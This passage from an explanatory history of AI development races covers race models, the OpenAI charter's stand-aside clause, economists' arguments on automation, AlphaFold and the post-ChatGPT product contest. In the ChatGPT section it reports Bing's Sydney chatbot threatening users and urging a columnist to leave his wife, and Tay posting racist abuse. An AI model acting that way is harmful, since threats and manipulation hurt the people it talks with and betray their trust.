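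*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 model to examine a promise by AI companies to give away much of any enormous future profit. It shows that, before anyone knows who is ahead, each firm's expected payoff rises in direct proportion to expected safety. If two firms at full enmity (μ = 1) will later learn each other's capabilities, each expects a payoff of one-sixth from an open race and one-half if both commit to complete safety beforehand. A team that knows it is trailing has no reason to sign an agreement, but it would have signed one gladly before it learned its position. Companies that want to limit a race should therefore probably make their promises early.

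Better safety research does not necessarily end a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds to the call that September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. It models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one possible pattern, firms that are level both pause, unless their systems are too far beyond what safety research can handle, in which case they race. In another, both race from the start, which can happen even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Which pattern occurs depends partly on what each firm expects of the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies related reasoning to the argument that nations should race.

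### People playing the race

All these results come from equations or simulations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In every round, they chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps.

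Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so nobody could plan to speed up just before the end. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. However, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the game. For a winner who had always played Unsafe, the probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and it was proportionally lower for those who had played Unsafe less often.

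At the 90 per cent level, Unsafe was usually a poor choice against a careful rival. Over an average race of nine rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe against someone who always chose Safe could expect about 12 points, while two players who always chose Safe would get 59 each. Participants in that group still chose Unsafe often.

Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people played Unsafe, and neither did a participant's appetite for risk, as measured in a separate gambling task. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were between 1.8 and 1.9 times as high if the rival had just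 played Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, the relationship was slightly reversed. These patterns also come from post hoc analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as causal.

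The experiment supports the 2013 model's account of teams reducing safety in response to each other, even if people do it more by copying than by calculating. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to leading language models, which adopted more extreme policies than people did. A simulation that uses such models in place of executives may therefore exaggerate how uniformly companies behave.

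### Talk of a race when nobody is racing

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, two Cambridge researchers, responded with *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Ó hÉigeartaigh had discussed the 2013 model with its authors, and he and Cave shared their worry that a real race would lead developers to cut corners. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that the language of a race does harm even if nobody is racing.

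Deciding how a society should use AI takes a long time and has to involve many people, including those who stand to lose. Saying that an enemy will win unless we hurry implies that there is no time to consult them. Questions about privacy or safety start to look like help for the other side. This can happen even if the supposed rival has no serious AI programme, because the harm comes from what people at home believe.

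Talk of a race can also start one. If one government announces that it must win, another may reasonably see this as a threat and increase its own spending, which then confirms the first government's fear. In 1997, Gubrud expected something similar of molecular manufacturing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh added that a race could leave the winner with too much power even if it ended without an accident. They proposed describing AI instead as a shared way to reach goals that most countries already have, an early version of the case for AI built for specific benefits.

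One objection to the argument against race language is that AI development may in fact be a race. By 2018 companies were competing hard for researchers, and emails between OpenAI's founders show that they feared a rival well before officials began to talk of a race. Avoiding the word would not have changed that. Race language has also helped fund useful work, as it did for American science teaching and space research during the contest with the Soviet Union. The argument is strongest against people who declare a race without checking whether the other side is competing.

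It also needs evidence that words change what people do, and some exists outside AI. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Roughly two-thirds of the students cooperated when it was called the Community Game and roughly one-third when it was called the Wall Street Game, though the rules and payments were identical. The students were playing for small sums, and governments and companies with billions at stake may ignore the label and focus on the payoffs. Still, players seem to use the label to judge what to expect from each other, and the race models suggest that such expectations matter.

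### When companies can afford to be careful

Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield examined those payoffs in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that companies already have reasons to be careful, since customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. These pressures weaken when buyers can't judge a product's safety, or when the harm falls on people who never bought it. A company that spends more on safety than the law and its customers demand may then fall behind one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone spent more.

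Suppose a company thinks that its rival will be careful with probability p. Call the value to the company A if both are careful, B if it alone is careful, C if it alone is careless, and D if both are careless. Being careful pays when

pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D.

Each of the paper's five conditions for cooperation changes one term. Companies cooperate more readily if they trust each other (higher p), if they share the gains when all of them are careful (higher A), if they lose little when others cheat (higher B), if they gain little by cheating themselves (lower C), and if they would all suffer when everyone is careless (lower D).

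Trust is the condition that people mention most, but on its own it may do nothing. Suppose a company gets 3 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only the rival cheats, 4 if only the company cheats, and 1 if both cheat. The company does better by cheating, whether it expects its rival to be careful or to cheat. If a liability law cuts the value of cheating a careful rival from 4 to 2, being careful is the better choice when the probability that the rival will be careful is above one-half. A company can then change the outcome by persuading its rival that it will be careful. Meetings between chief executives are therefore likely to achieve more once a law or an insurer has made cheating less profitable.

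Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs that discourage cooperation, working together on common research problems, opening development to outside oversight and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Outside oversight can be compatible with the finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because that finding concerns knowledge of who is ahead. An inspector can confirm that a company tests its models properly, which gives rivals a reason to do the same, without revealing how good the models are.

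### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. In the 2013 model, this removes one team from the race and reduces its enmity towards the leader to zero. OpenAI also made the promise before it could know whether it would be ahead.

OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is value-aligned, and it is least likely to say so of a rival it distrusts, the case that is most dangerous in the model. Its founders would hardly have called DeepMind value-aligned in 2015. The charter also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so OpenAI and a rival that qualified would still have to negotiate what "assisting" meant.

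As of late 2026 the promise still stands, in a weak form. OpenAI's December 2024 plan to change its corporate structure did not mention the charter. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose a revised plan if OpenAI met several conditions. One was that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, welcomed this as a renewal of the promise in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It also pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can still take action if OpenAI ignores the conditions they set.

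Then in April 2026 Sam Altman published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), that did not mention standing aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer stand aside. That probably goes too far, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August with the clause intact, and Altman promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change but did not announce that this one had. He did expect periods of working with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But companies that collaborate in this way can all carry on afterwards, so none gives up its chance of coming first, as it would by standing aside.

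In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it remains committed to the clause, and to describe what it has done to prepare. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, argues that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A company that believes this has a principled reason to stay in the race, much like the reason its founders gave for entering it. The clause also covers only a project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. If Greg Brockman was right in September that OpenAI had already reached AGI, no rival can now meet that condition, and the promise no longer applies even though no one has withdrawn it.

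## 2018 to 2022: economists argue for aiding workers, and AlphaFold supplies an example

In the models of an AI race, a safe AI is a success. Several economists object that an AI system could do exactly what its makers intended and still leave many people worse off, because its makers intended it to do those people's jobs. They prefer AI that lets people do things they could not do before.

### When a machine is only slightly cheaper

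The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks and assume that firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. In an insurance office, for example, the staff answer calls, enter claims, look for fraud and settle disputes. Software that enters claims takes away one of the tasks they were paid to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. The software also has a productivity effect. It makes insurance cheaper to provide, so the office may sell more policies and need more people to answer calls, and its customers have more left to spend on other things. Demand for workers rises only if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect.

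New tasks can also offset automation, for example if the office starts hiring people to review the software's decisions or to advise customers on flood risk. In the model, new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines always raise the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

The productivity effect can be tiny. Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 a day and a machine can do the same job for 95. The firm saves 5 by buying the machine. If the worker immediately moves to another job worth 100, society also gains 5, because the old work still gets done, the worker produces 100 elsewhere, and the machine uses 95 worth of resources. But the worker has lost the original job, and the next one may be worse.

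| Value of the worker's next job | Firm | Worker | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 95 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| 80 | +5 | −20 | −15 |
| No job | +5 | −100 | −95 |

The firm makes the same decision in every row, because it saves 5 whatever happens to the worker. The last row ignores any value the worker gets from free time. A machine that cost 20 would displace the same worker, but it would leave 80 instead of 5 to spend on other people's work. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about what they call "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people.

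They looked for these effects in American industry data. From 1947 to 1987, displacement and new tasks were roughly in balance. Over the following three decades, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks appeared and productivity grew more slowly. They inferred automation and new tasks indirectly, from changes in the share of an industry's income that goes to workers, but that share can also fall because a few firms gain market power. Most of the automation in those years came from robots and ordinary software, so the data show that displacement can outpace new tasks but don't establish that AI will have this effect.

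Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make the problem harder. In this model, new tasks help workers only if people are better suited to them than machines are. A system that met OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, could probably do many of the new tasks too. That would weaken the common reply to fears about automation, that new jobs have always appeared.

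In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) did not call this outcome inevitable. He found no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial, and blamed them on how companies and governments were using AI rather than on the technology itself. He doubted that more competition alone would prevent them, and suggested that governments might have to redirect AI research.

### The Turing trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that too many researchers and firms still aim to build machines that imitate humans, and that their success would deprive most people of their bargaining power.

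A firm that cannot manage without an employee has to pay that person well and listen to them. Much of the employee's bargaining power comes from knowledge in their head, which nobody else can own. Once a machine can do the job, that knowledge is in software, which someone can own and copy. The firm may be able to hold down pay without even buying the machine, because a worker it could replace for 95 will struggle to hold out for 100.

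A government could tax the owners and share out the money. But people who lived on such payments would have nothing to withhold if the payments stopped, and the owners would have the wealth to influence politics. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who lose their economic power also lose the means to regain it. He compares it to free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers, but this mostly did not happen.

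AI that helps people do new things avoids this, in his view, because the firm still needs those people. He also thinks it creates more value. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, such as herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick, they would have had plenty of leisure and very cheap pots, but no antibiotics. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and about 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

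Brynjolfsson argues that firms need persuading to aid people, even if doing so is worth more, because imitating people is easier to organise. A researcher who copies a human skill knows that the task is possible and can measure the result against human performance. A manager can replace a person with a machine in one task and compare the costs, without redesigning the business. Robot cashiers, for example, would have saved a bookshop some money, but Amazon had to rethink how people find and buy books.

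Taxes also encourage firms to replace workers with machines. In 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, and employers paid payroll taxes on staff but not on machines. Suppose a worker is paid $100, which is exactly how much they value their time, payroll tax raises the firm's cost to $110, and a machine that does the same work costs $105. The firm saves $5 by buying the machine. If the worker then stops working, they are no worse off, but the government loses $10 in tax, so society loses $5 overall.

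These incentives exist whether or not anyone wants to build AGI. A company that dropped AGI to automate call centres instead would have a specific goal, a product and paying customers, but it would still be doing what Brynjolfsson warns against. His argument therefore supports only specific goals that leave work for people to do.

It is also hard to tell in advance which goals those are. A bulldozer, for example, makes its driver more valuable but replaces a dozen people with shovels. Brynjolfsson concedes that the distinction is clearer in theory than in practice. This is one reason he prefers broad measures, such as fairer taxes and support for training, to rules about which technologies to build.

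Studies of AI at work since then show how easily a tool that aids workers can also help replace them. *Generative AI at Work*, which Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published in 2025, followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents using the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and novices gained most. But the assistant had learned from conversations in which the best agents did well, so it also moved their knowledge into software that the company could give to everyone else. The best agents gained little from the assistant and became easier to replace.

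In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that, after late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where people mainly used it to assist their own work. This pattern is consistent with the Turing trap, but firms also cut hiring in those years for other reasons, and the records are not enough to fully separate the causes. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) draws on Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu to suggest tax breaks or research funding for tools that complement workers, such as software that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil.

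### "How AI Fails Us" and its alternatives

Economists, computer scientists and a political theorist attacked the companies' goals more broadly in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). In the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, they found commitments to competing with humans, making machines autonomous, and concentrating money and decisions in a small group of engineers. They argued that the first two lead to the third because a system's intelligence seems more impressive the more resources go into it and the fewer people take part.

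They compared the result to Soviet central planning, which failed partly because planners could not take in the local knowledge of millions of people and so pursued a few crude targets. The comparison fits the decision about what to build, which a few companies make for everyone, but it fits the use of a general-purpose model much less well because users decide what to ask it.

Siddarth and colleagues proposed three other aims. Complementarity means designing technology to add to what people and institutions already do. Participation means giving people a say in the goals as well as help in reaching them. Mutualism means supporting many approaches that can build on one another, including by reporting how each technology shifts wealth and power. Their examples include Wikipedia, a bird-recording project with more than a billion observations from volunteers, and Taiwan's online platforms for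 public deliberation, in which more than half the population had taken part.

These examples show that useful technology need not imitate people, but Siddarth and colleagues admit that they have no measure of the total value their alternatives produce. They also praise Copilot, a programming assistant, as a collaborative alternative to GPT-3, the large language model they consider perhaps the most extreme case of concentrated investment. But Copilot ran on a descendant of GPT-3, which undermines the division they draw.

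### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined whether AI researchers were writing about fewer topics, as we would expect if one vision had taken over the field. They used a large archive of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Software sorted the words in AI abstracts into more than 550 usable topics, and the researchers measured how widely each year's papers spread across them. One of their measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means a narrower field. The total is 0.25 if four topics are equally popular, and 0.52 if one topic has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each.

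Diversity rose strongly after 2012 with the spread of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Diversity then levelled off from about 2017 and may have begun to fall by 2020. "Stagnation" describes this better than the title's "narrowing".

When the researchers compared random samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors covered a narrower range than the rest on every measure. The difference was less certain when they compared individual organisations with similar output. Only five of 18 estimates were clearly distinguishable from zero, though all five suggested that companies were narrower. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT and Stanford, which often work with companies. Company papers also received roughly twice as many citations as the rest, even after allowing for topic and year, so a narrow group may have influenced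 many other researchers, though the data cannot show whether it did.

Companies wrote relatively more about recommendation systems, advertising and graphics chips, while universities wrote relatively more about medical scans, patient care, epidemics and law. If company money distorted research priorities before 2020, it seems to have shifted them more towards selling things than towards general intelligence. That counts against the idea that product goals would correct the distortion.

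Benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, are a likely cause of the change in methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes work by Koch and Peterson, who partly blame benchmarks for the rapid decline of several older approaches after about 2014. Deep learning reliably scores higher with more data and computing power, so a researcher who needs a record score to publish has little reason to try anything else.

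Language models have since become far more prominent. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. Fewer than 340 a year had a keyword about language models up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, a rise from under 4 per cent of papers to about 19 per cent. Between 2022 and 2025 the conferences grew so much that the number of papers without such a keyword also almost doubled.

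In these counts, a change in method can look like a change in subject. A paper that uses a language model to translate may count as language-model research, although ten years earlier the same work would have counted as translation research. Standard wording can also make papers seem more alike. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found an apparent loss of diversity in health and life sciences, but much of the similarity came from such wording rather than from the papers' topics. Critics of the race would also welcome some of the new topics, such as safety, where *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found growth between 2020 and 2025 across more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences.

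There is therefore fairly good evidence that the field converged on one method, but only weak evidence that this deprived people of useful inventions. Klinger and colleagues assumed that diversity is valuable, because unfashionable ideas sometimes become important later, as the main ideas behind deep learning did. They acknowledged that some researchers may use different methods only because they lack the skills or equipment for better ones. One method can also serve very different purposes, and AlphaFold, the critics' favourite example of AI built for a specific goal, was a deep-learning system.

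### AlphaFold

Siddarth and colleagues call DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a "canonical illustration" of the better approach. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does and where a drug could attach to it. Working out a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2020 scientists had put about 170,000 shapes in a public archive, but they knew the amino-acid sequences of many millions more proteins. If a computer could work out the shape from the sequence, they could skip much of the laboratory work.

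The field already had a fair way of measuring progress. Since 1994 a competition called CASP has asked teams to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Experimenters have found these shapes but not yet published them, so nobody can look up the answers. The judges line up each prediction with the real shape and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom.) The main score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent within those distances would score about 84.

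The organisers regarded a score of around 90 as comparable to laboratory results. DeepMind won in 2018 with a first version that scored well below that. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold reached a median of 92.4, and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. DeepMind released the program in 2021 and launched a free database of predicted shapes with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database grew to more than 200 million shapes the following year. By October 2024 more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold, according to the Nobel committee. That month DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and David Baker of the University of Washington won the other half for designing new proteins.

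AlphaFold left some questions about protein shapes unanswered. Its first set of predictions for human proteins gave confident positions for only 58 per cent of the amino acids, partly because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. It also usually predicts a single fixed structure, although proteins move. But it marks the less certain parts of each prediction, so biologists know which ones to check.

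In the task model, AlphaFold is automation because it does a task that people used to do. But it does the task so much more cheaply that it creates work around it, such as testing drugs against proteins whose shapes were previously unknown. This is the opposite of the machine that costs 95. The example suggests that the critics really object to automation that saves little or leaves people nothing to do afterwards, and that a specific goal is valuable when it avoids both.

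Defenders of the AGI goal can reply that a company pursuing AGI built AlphaFold. That goal helped DeepMind attract the researchers and Google's money. AlphaFold also relied on attention, a technique for working out which parts of the input are relevant to each other, which Google researchers had made central to machine translation in 2017. Research on general methods therefore clearly helped, but DeepMind built AlphaFold without general intelligence, which nobody had. Its team built knowledge of geometry and evolution into a system that could only predict protein structures. In 2021 Baker's university laboratory produced a program nearly as accurate as AlphaFold, though only after DeepMind had outlined its approach. This history supports funding broad research alongside specific projects, but it doesn't settle whether DeepMind needed AGI as its goal to do both.

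A more serious difficulty is that few problems suit AI so well. Hassabis looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Protein folding has all of these, but teaching has no agreed measure of success, and its most important results take years to appear. Researchers may therefore keep choosing the problems that suit their tools. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that in most scientific fields, the five most common topics accounted for a share of AI-based work about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other work. This fits that worry but does not explain the cause.

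The data for AlphaFold also took half a century to collect. A common estimate is that each structure cost about $100,000 to determine, which puts the cost of the 170,000 structures in the archive at about $17 billion, much of it public money. A government that wanted similar successes elsewhere could begin by paying for the measurements and a fair test, and let companies and universities compete to build the AI.

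## 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT turns the contest into one over products

### A million users in five days

AlphaFold's users were mostly biologists, but anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. A million people did so within five days. According to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, the chatbot also convinced Silicon Valley that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain a great deal. A product's popularity is poor evidence for either belief. But from then on, companies could use the same general-purpose model to compete for both customers and AGI, because a better model gave them a better chatbot to sell and, in their view, brought them closer to AGI.

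In the 2013 race model, teams earned nothing until one of them won. ChatGPT showed that developers could earn money during the race. In the 2019 simulations, such earnings often favoured careful developers if the race was long, so it wasn't obvious in advance whether competing for customers would make the race more dangerous.

Google had similar chatbots in development but had held them back, partly because it feared what they might say and the legal consequences. By December 2022 the company saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the phrase was not his but didn't deny that someone in management had used it, Fortune (2023) noted. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing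 harms, and employees at Meta circulated memos asking for faster approvals, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. In an internal presentation, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Faster reviews aren't necessarily less careful, but the race models do predict that a company will accept more risk when a rival releases a product.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, moved before Google. On February 7, 2023, it added a chatbot to Bing, its search engine, long a distant second to Google's. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", a remark that opens Neuron Makers' *Code Red*. Google was unprepared for the speed of the release, according to Mollman (2023). Tercek recounts in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics* that Bard, the chatbot Google showed off that week, got a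 fact about a space telescope wrong, and that investors wiped $100 billion off the value of Google's parent company in a day.

In March, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch of a chatbot because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Ethicists and other staff at Microsoft had raised similar concerns ten months earlier. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reported that both companies released their chatbots anyway. The Microsoft employees objected before ChatGPT existed, so the race did not cause their dispute with the company, though it probably contributed to Microsoft's decision to release the chatbot.

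Bing's chatbot soon behaved erratically. It called itself Sydney, a name Microsoft had used internally, and insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. It threatened others, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. The company had received some warning in November 2022, when someone who had used an early version complained on its support forum that Sydney was rude.

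Testing before launches also seems to have become more hurried. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of tests and adjustments. According to employees who spoke to The Washington Post, the company gave its safety staff about a week to test GPT-4o for the most dangerous abilities before its launch in May 2024, and sent out invitations to the launch party before they had finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4 and may have needed less testing. Still, sending out invitations before testing is finished makes it awkward for a company to act on a bad result.

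### The case for releasing early

In February 2023, a week after Microsoft restricted its chatbot, OpenAI defended early release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It argued for what is now called iterative deployment, or releasing successive systems to the public so that developers and society can learn from each before the next. OpenAI thought a gradual transition would let people and governments see what AI does, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. It considered planning in private a poor substitute because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. OpenAI most wanted to avoid a "one shot to get it right" scenario, in which the public first encounters powerful AI when it is already too dangerous to learn from by trial and error.

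Politicians mostly ignored researchers' published warnings about AI for years before ChatGPT's release, but they began to respond after it. Within a year, seven American companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and Britain had held an international summit on AI safety.

Real use also exposes faults that testers miss. Suppose a chatbot turns abusive in one conversation out of 10,000. Fifty testers who each hold 20 conversations have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it happen. If a million people each hold one conversation in a day, it will happen about 100 times that day. Bing's worst behaviour roughly fits this pattern, since it tended to appear in unusually long conversations.

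The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a broader version of this argument. He could not think of another field in which engineers made something safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used both, noticed failures and corrected them. But the makers of an airliner also have to satisfy a regulator before it carries passengers, and OpenAI needed no such approval to release ChatGPT. The argument also depends on people surviving the first failure and somebody acting on the report. Mollman attributes Microsoft's 2023 lead over Google partly to the earlier failure of its chatbot Tay. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016, within a day of its launch, because users had taught it to post racist abuse, but that experience did not prevent Sydney's threats.

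Courts and customers can punish failure too. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The case gives businesses a reason to check their chatbots, but it put less pressure on the companies that train the models. A court may also punish the user instead. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, but OpenAI paid nothing.

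Investors' reactions are harder to interpret. They punished Google for Bard's mistake, but Tercek also describes a widespread perception that Google had missed the first round and was losing momentum. Two months later Samsung was reportedly considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones, where Google's contract was worth $3 billion a year to the company, according to Fortune. Google could reasonably have concluded that it needed both to check its facts and to move faster.

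OpenAI had a more technical reason for starting early. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that it is safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If developers worked out how to build AGI only after decades of chip-making, they could run it at once on an enormous stock of chips, and it might improve faster than anyone could respond. Building it while chips are still scarce reduces this "compute overhang". But the argument fails if early products cause a boom in chip-making, as ChatGPT did. In early 2024 Altman was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production.

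OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, for example if deployment helped malicious users or accelerated an unsafe race, but it gave no test for when that would be. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in 2026, at the American government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners while officials assessed what the model could do. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Limited release delays access for criminals and keeps part of the benefit of deployment, because outsiders can still find faults.

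### What a launch can cost

Each launch can also provoke rivals. When OpenAI released GPT-4, its safety report on the model described "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would speed up competitors and lower safety standards. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how to reduce this risk, and their suggestions included waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, though it said that concern about acceleration was one reason it had already spent eight months on safety work.

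Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman had declared a code red over Google's Gemini, three years after Google's own emergency. According to press accounts of his memo, OpenAI would postpone work on advertising and on agents for health and shopping so that it could improve ChatGPT. Its decision to put a general product ahead of a health product under pressure should discourage anyone who hopes that competition for customers will lead companies towards specific benefits.

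Critics also say that product revenue pays for larger general-purpose models. It helps, but OpenAI reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so investors were still paying for much of the work. Products also take resources away from research. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel that his competitors use much of their computing power to serve customers, and that they also need engineers, salespeople and research into product features. He thought this left them with much less for research than their budgets suggest. Even so, the companies with large numbers of customers have also trained the strongest models, which suggests that products have helped fund this work more than they have hindered it. Strong models also attract customers, though, so this evidence is not conclusive.

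The best-known complaint that products displace safety work came from Jan Leike, who led research at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend. In 2023 he and Sutskever took charge of a new "Superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing resources, according to Lawfare. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and his team had been "struggling for compute".

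Leike was in a good position to know how much computing power his team received, but he had also lost an argument about priorities, and his statement did not identify a product that was unsafe to release. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's evidence does not establish that, because a company could take the risk seriously and still doubt that this team was the best way to reduce it. Sutskever wrote in the same week that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which also sells a chatbot, so he presumably did not think safety and products were incompatible.

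Leike did not object to AGI as a goal either. In the same statement, he urged OpenAI's staff to "feel the AGI" and act with the seriousness their work deserved. Many critics of the race want companies to think less about AGI and more about useful products, but Leike thought OpenAI was too much like an ordinary software company and that taking AGI seriously would make it more careful.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it had capped its shareholders' returns so that they would have less to gain from deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The company dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

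### A company that promised not to sell anything yet

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised that "short-term commercial pressures" would not affect its work on safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. Sutskever told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Global Village Space, that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. SSI was still competing to build superintelligence, though not for customers. Its founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, according to Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*. By waiting to release a product, they would also give up the chance to learn from users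 as OpenAI was doing.

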